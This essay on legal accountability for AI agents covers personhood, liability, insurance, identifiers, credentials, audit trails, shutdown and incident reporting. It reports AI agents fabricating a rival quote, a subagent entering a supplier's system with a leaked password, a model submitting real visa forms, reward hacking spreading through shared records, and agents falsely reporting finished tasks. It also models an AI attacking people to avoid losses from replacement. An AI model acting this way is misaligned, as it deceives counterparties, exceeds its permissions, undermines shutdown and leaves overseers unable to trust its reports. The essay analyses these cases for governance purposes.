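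Trade brings peace only if it is worth more than 2 to each side, because a surprise attack gains 2 more than leaving the other side alone. An AI system could be better than people at everything and still gain by trading with them, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. But unlike the surgeon, an AI system could be copied to do the extra work. If running another copy costs less than paying a person, human work may be worth very little to the system, and a gain from trade of only 1 would not prevent an attack.

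The value of trade also depends on how long the AI system expects it to last. The 4 could come from trade worth 0.4 a year, if each side values next year's gains at 90% of this year's (0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 and so on adds up to 4). If the AI system expects its developer to replace it after two years, it can expect only 0.76 from trade. Peace is then worth 3.76 to it, less than the 5 it would get from attacking. Developers now replace their models within months. Contract and property rights would therefore do little for peace unless the system's owner also had to accept limits on when it could shut the system down, or unless the system cared about what happened after its replacement. Limiting shutdown is a serious drawback for a safety measure, since switching a system off is one of the few measures that work if it turns out to be dangerous.

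Rights could also make an attack more attractive, because an AI system that owns property can buy computing power, lawyers and political influence. If this raised the system's benefit from a surprise attack to 8, up from 5, peace would collapse again. Kolt warns that AI systems with rights could use them to shape the law in their own favour, as companies have done, sometimes against the public interest. The AI system would also have to trust humans not to repeal its rights once it had saved some money, and statutes like Idaho's and Utah's give it little reason to.

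The argument is strongest for a fairly narrow period, when AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need what people produce. It also concerns a conflict between two sides with lasting goals of their own. But the purchasing agent lied because the retailer wanted lower costs, so paying the agent a salary would not have helped the supplier.

### A shield for the people behind the machine

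Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against AI personhood in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could create such persons, since legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that it can grant as it chooses. But they object that a company could assign its riskiest work to an AI person with few assets, leaving anyone harmed with a claim against something that cannot pay and would not be deterred by losing. Air Canada tried to shift liability to its chatbot in roughly this way, and AI personhood would have made its argument credible.

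Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up to steady the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The Council was a legal person in its own right, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover the debts from those governments.

A law could require every AI person to hold money or insurance, but a fund that is too small makes matters worse. Suppose the retailer can buy the $3,000 check from the earlier worked example, which reduces the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 3% to 1%. A retailer that had to pay for the whole loss would buy it. If the purchasing agent is a separate person with a $50,000 fund, the retailer has only $50,000 at stake. The check would then save it an average of only $1,000 a year (0.02 × $50,000), so the retailer wouldn't buy it. The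 supplier would face three times the risk it faces with the check, and could recover only a quarter of its loss.

Compulsory insurance for the full $200,000 would solve the payment problem. It would also restore the incentive to take care, if the insurer can tell whether the check is in place. An insurer that only covered its expected costs would charge $6,000 without the check and $2,000 with it, so the retailer would save $1,000 after spending $3,000 on the check. If the insurer cannot tell, it has to charge everyone the same, and the retailer has no reason to install the check. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, insurance does not seem to have improved companies' computer security much, and it is unclear whether the insurers now selling AI policies will get good enough data to do better.

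None of this requires the AI agent to be a legal person. Legislatures already make car owners insure their cars, and could make the retailer insure the purchasing agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* would likewise keep AI systems as objects, each tied to a legal person who answers for it. Personhood would probably add little even when an AI agent runs with nobody identifiable in charge. A victim could reach only the agent's own assets, and such an agent is the least likely to have a fund or a paid-up insurance policy. A government could refuse to recognise an AI person until somebody had paid in enough money, but it would then know who that was and could hold them responsible directly.

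## Identity, records and monitoring for AI agents

Holding someone responsible for an AI agent requires knowing which person or company that is, and the victim often doesn't know. The supplier has some emails from the purchasing agent, and perhaps a line in a server log showing that something entered its pricing system. For a product liability claim, it must identify the version of the software that caused the harm. Under agency law, it must know what the retailer had permitted, and for vicarious liability, which company the agent was working for. A claim based on intent also depends on what instruction the agent received and what people knew about its conduct.

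Government departments have the same problem. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications, filed in May and August. The department processed none of them, but it seems to have learned where they came from only when Anthropic reported them.

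### Serial numbers and staff passes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one conversation or task with its own history. In the paper's example, the identifier has two parts. One names the system, so a developer that discovers a fault can trace every instance of the faulty version, as a carmaker does in a recall. The other names the instance, because two copies of the same model may have different users and instructions. A digital fingerprint of the model can't tell these copies apart, because all agents from the same release can share it (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026).

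The identifier can also link to other information, such as past incidents or the agents that an instance has created, just as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history.

Somebody still has to connect the identifier to a person or company that can pay damages. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to number plates. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register for AI systems that write scientific papers. Every entry must link to at least one human researcher, who is accountable for any fabricated data.

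Identifiers draw on product law, while credentials are more like the staff pass and spending limit of an employee who makes purchases for a company. A credential states what an AI agent may do, for whom and until when, and another computer can check it before accepting a request. Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Chan and colleagues objected in 2025 that an OAuth token works with only one service and cannot link a subagent to the agent that created it.

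*Law at the Speed of AI* describes several systems that companies have built since then: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools and data; the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate; and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manage agents' identities. These can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. If an intern at the retailer has access to the ordering system and authorises an agent to spend $120,000, the agent's credential will pass every technical check, even if the intern had no authority to approve the purchase.

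### One task, two AI agents

Suppose a manager at the retailer tells the purchasing agent to cut the cost of soft drinks, spend no more than $50,000 and stay out of other companies' systems. The purchasing agent creates a second AI agent, the price checker, and asks it for the lowest price the supplier would accept. The price checker finds a password that the supplier's staff left on a public web page, uses it to enter the supplier's pricing system and sends back a figure. The purchasing agent then invents a quote from a rival supplier to push the supplier down to that price.

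| Step | Record needed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Manager instructs the purchasing agent | The instruction, the manager's identity and the limits | What the retailer permitted |
| Purchasing agent creates the price checker | Both identifiers, the new instruction and the permissions passed on | Whether the ban on entering other systems reached the price checker |
| Price checker enters the pricing system | The supplier's server log and the price checker's log of its actions | Which agent entered, and how |
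| Price checker sends back a figure | The figure and its source | Whether the purchasing agent had been told where the figure came from |
| Purchasing agent sends the false quote | The email and every price the agent had looked at | Whether any rival had quoted |

The purchasing agent passed on the goal but left out the ban. An investigator who read only the manager's instruction and the price checker's log would see a retailer that seemed careful and an agent that did what it was asked. The investigator also needs the record of the handoff to see where the ban was lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore calls for an auditable chain with one entry for each handoff between agents.

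Credentials could preserve some limits automatically. If the issuing system never gives a new agent more permissions than its creator has, the $50,000 limit applies whether or not the purchasing agent mentions it. But the price checker logged in with a stolen password, and the retailer could have prevented that only by blocking connections to unapproved sites.

Longer chains are more likely to have gaps. If 2% of handoffs go unrecorded, a chain of ten handoffs has a gap about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Users may also break the chain on purpose. In one scenario in Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper, an AI agent creates subagents at several AI companies to make scam calls, and the police use the identifiers to trace the user. The scammer could avoid this by choosing companies that issue no identifiers, or by copying text from one agent to another by hand. The police might also find the scammer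 by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the identifiers would mainly save time.

### Switching an AI agent off

A website can block an AI agent that misbehaves, but the agent can go to another site. If it carries the same identifier everywhere, complaints from several sites reach its deployer, which can investigate and stop the agent.

Stopping the purchasing agent does not stop the price checker, so a shutdown order has to follow the same links as the records. A useful fallback is to have each credential expire after, say, an hour unless the retailer renews it, so that a forgotten agent soon loses its access. The off switch should also be beyond the agent's reach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026 can quarantine an AI agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its sandbox.

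All this depends on somebody noticing the problem, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What governments ask for, and what is binding

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends giving each AI agent its own identity, tied where necessary to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and recording every delegation of authority. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

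The United States is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists identity, authorisation and security among the initiative's priorities. NIST's standards bind private companies only if a law or contract adopts them.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The price checker's break-in would fit this definition. The document recommends that companies give agents only the access they need, send network traffic through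 a monitored gateway, confine communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. It also recommends telling the affected parties about an incident as well as the government, and telling the affected parties would help the supplier.

The White House has used stronger language. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The group was responding to Anthropic's disclosures, which also included a false murder tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which the group says the process "is not optional" but names no penalty.

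The demand does not appear to be legally binding. The statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies but no statute. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the document that the companies signed on 29 September as a set of voluntary commitments. Ignoring the demand would still be risky for a company, because the chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the group and the Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

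The group has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. It has also commissioned a report that will cover model control and accountability, Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. An outside check is useful only if the checker is reliable. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

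Some reporting duties are legally binding, such as those in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines such incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the visa applications would probably not count. Neither law would require the retailer to report what its purchasing agent did.

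Companies also have a reason not to report incidents, since a report can become evidence against them. In November the White House group urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Reducing or waiving fines in return for reports is reasonable, but it should not take away victims' right to compensation.

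### When no single AI agent is to blame

Recent studies of groups of AI agents suggest that when a group fails, there may be no single agent that went wrong, although investigators usually search the records for one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to give up and explain why if it could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

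In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. In another, a warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20% when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

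The tasks were all programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The choice of model also matters a good deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Still, the results are awkward for anyone who wants AI agents to keep full records, because the cheating spread through the shared record. A company should keep its audit log where other agents cannot read it.

Teams can also do harm without any agent breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for every agent in each comparison. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With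 Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents.

The reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. On a second task, recommending news articles, this explanation was less well supported, and the gap for Mythos Preview was only three points. A result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software.

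Shapira and colleagues used a less controlled setting. They gave six AI agents their own email accounts and computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to each other. The studies show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. An agent's own records also need checking, because the agents could rewrite their operating instructions and several reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The supplier's server log would therefore be better evidence of what the price checker did than the price checker's own account.

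If one company runs the whole group, a court can attribute every agent's acts to that company without working out which agent cheated first. The sepsis software is a harder case because each agent wrote its own part, and a court that asks whether a human employee would have committed a wrong by doing the same may find no wrongdoer. It would be better to hold responsible whoever set up a team in which nobody had to check the combined work. Employers already have to organise work safely, and a legislature could similarly require deployers to test a team of agents as a unit and put someone in charge of its safety.

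Groups of agents from different companies are even harder to deal with. Suppose one company's purchasing agent copies a trick that another company's agent left in a shared code library. A court could divide the damages between the two companies, but it would need records from both, and each would prefer to produce only those that show the other was at fault.

### Privacy, competition and open models

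A full log of what an AI agent does for someone may reveal their health, finances and politics. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal the database linking identifiers to users, or that governments could force companies to hand it over. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Storing users' names with an intermediary limits who sees them but also creates an obvious target for attack.

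Identifiers can also help a dominant company shut out its rivals. A compulsory label would have let Amazon block Perplexity's shopping agent, hurting customers who preferred it to Amazon's own tools. Lawmakers who require labels should therefore limit the reasons a large platform may use to block a labelled agent.

Open models are the hardest to include in an identifier system, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, with no company to issue the identifier. The 2024 paper suggests a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. A similar service for AI agents could show that two messages came from the same agent, but it might not identify anyone a victim could sue.

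If websites refused every agent without an identifier, they would exclude hobbyists and researchers along with criminals. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments instead. Services could require identifiers for large payments or for contacting people. Elsewhere, they could admit unidentified agents but limit how many requests they make. This is a sensible compromise, since banks and telephone companies already check their customers and can refuse service. It would not have kept the price checker out of the supplier's pricing system, which required only a password.
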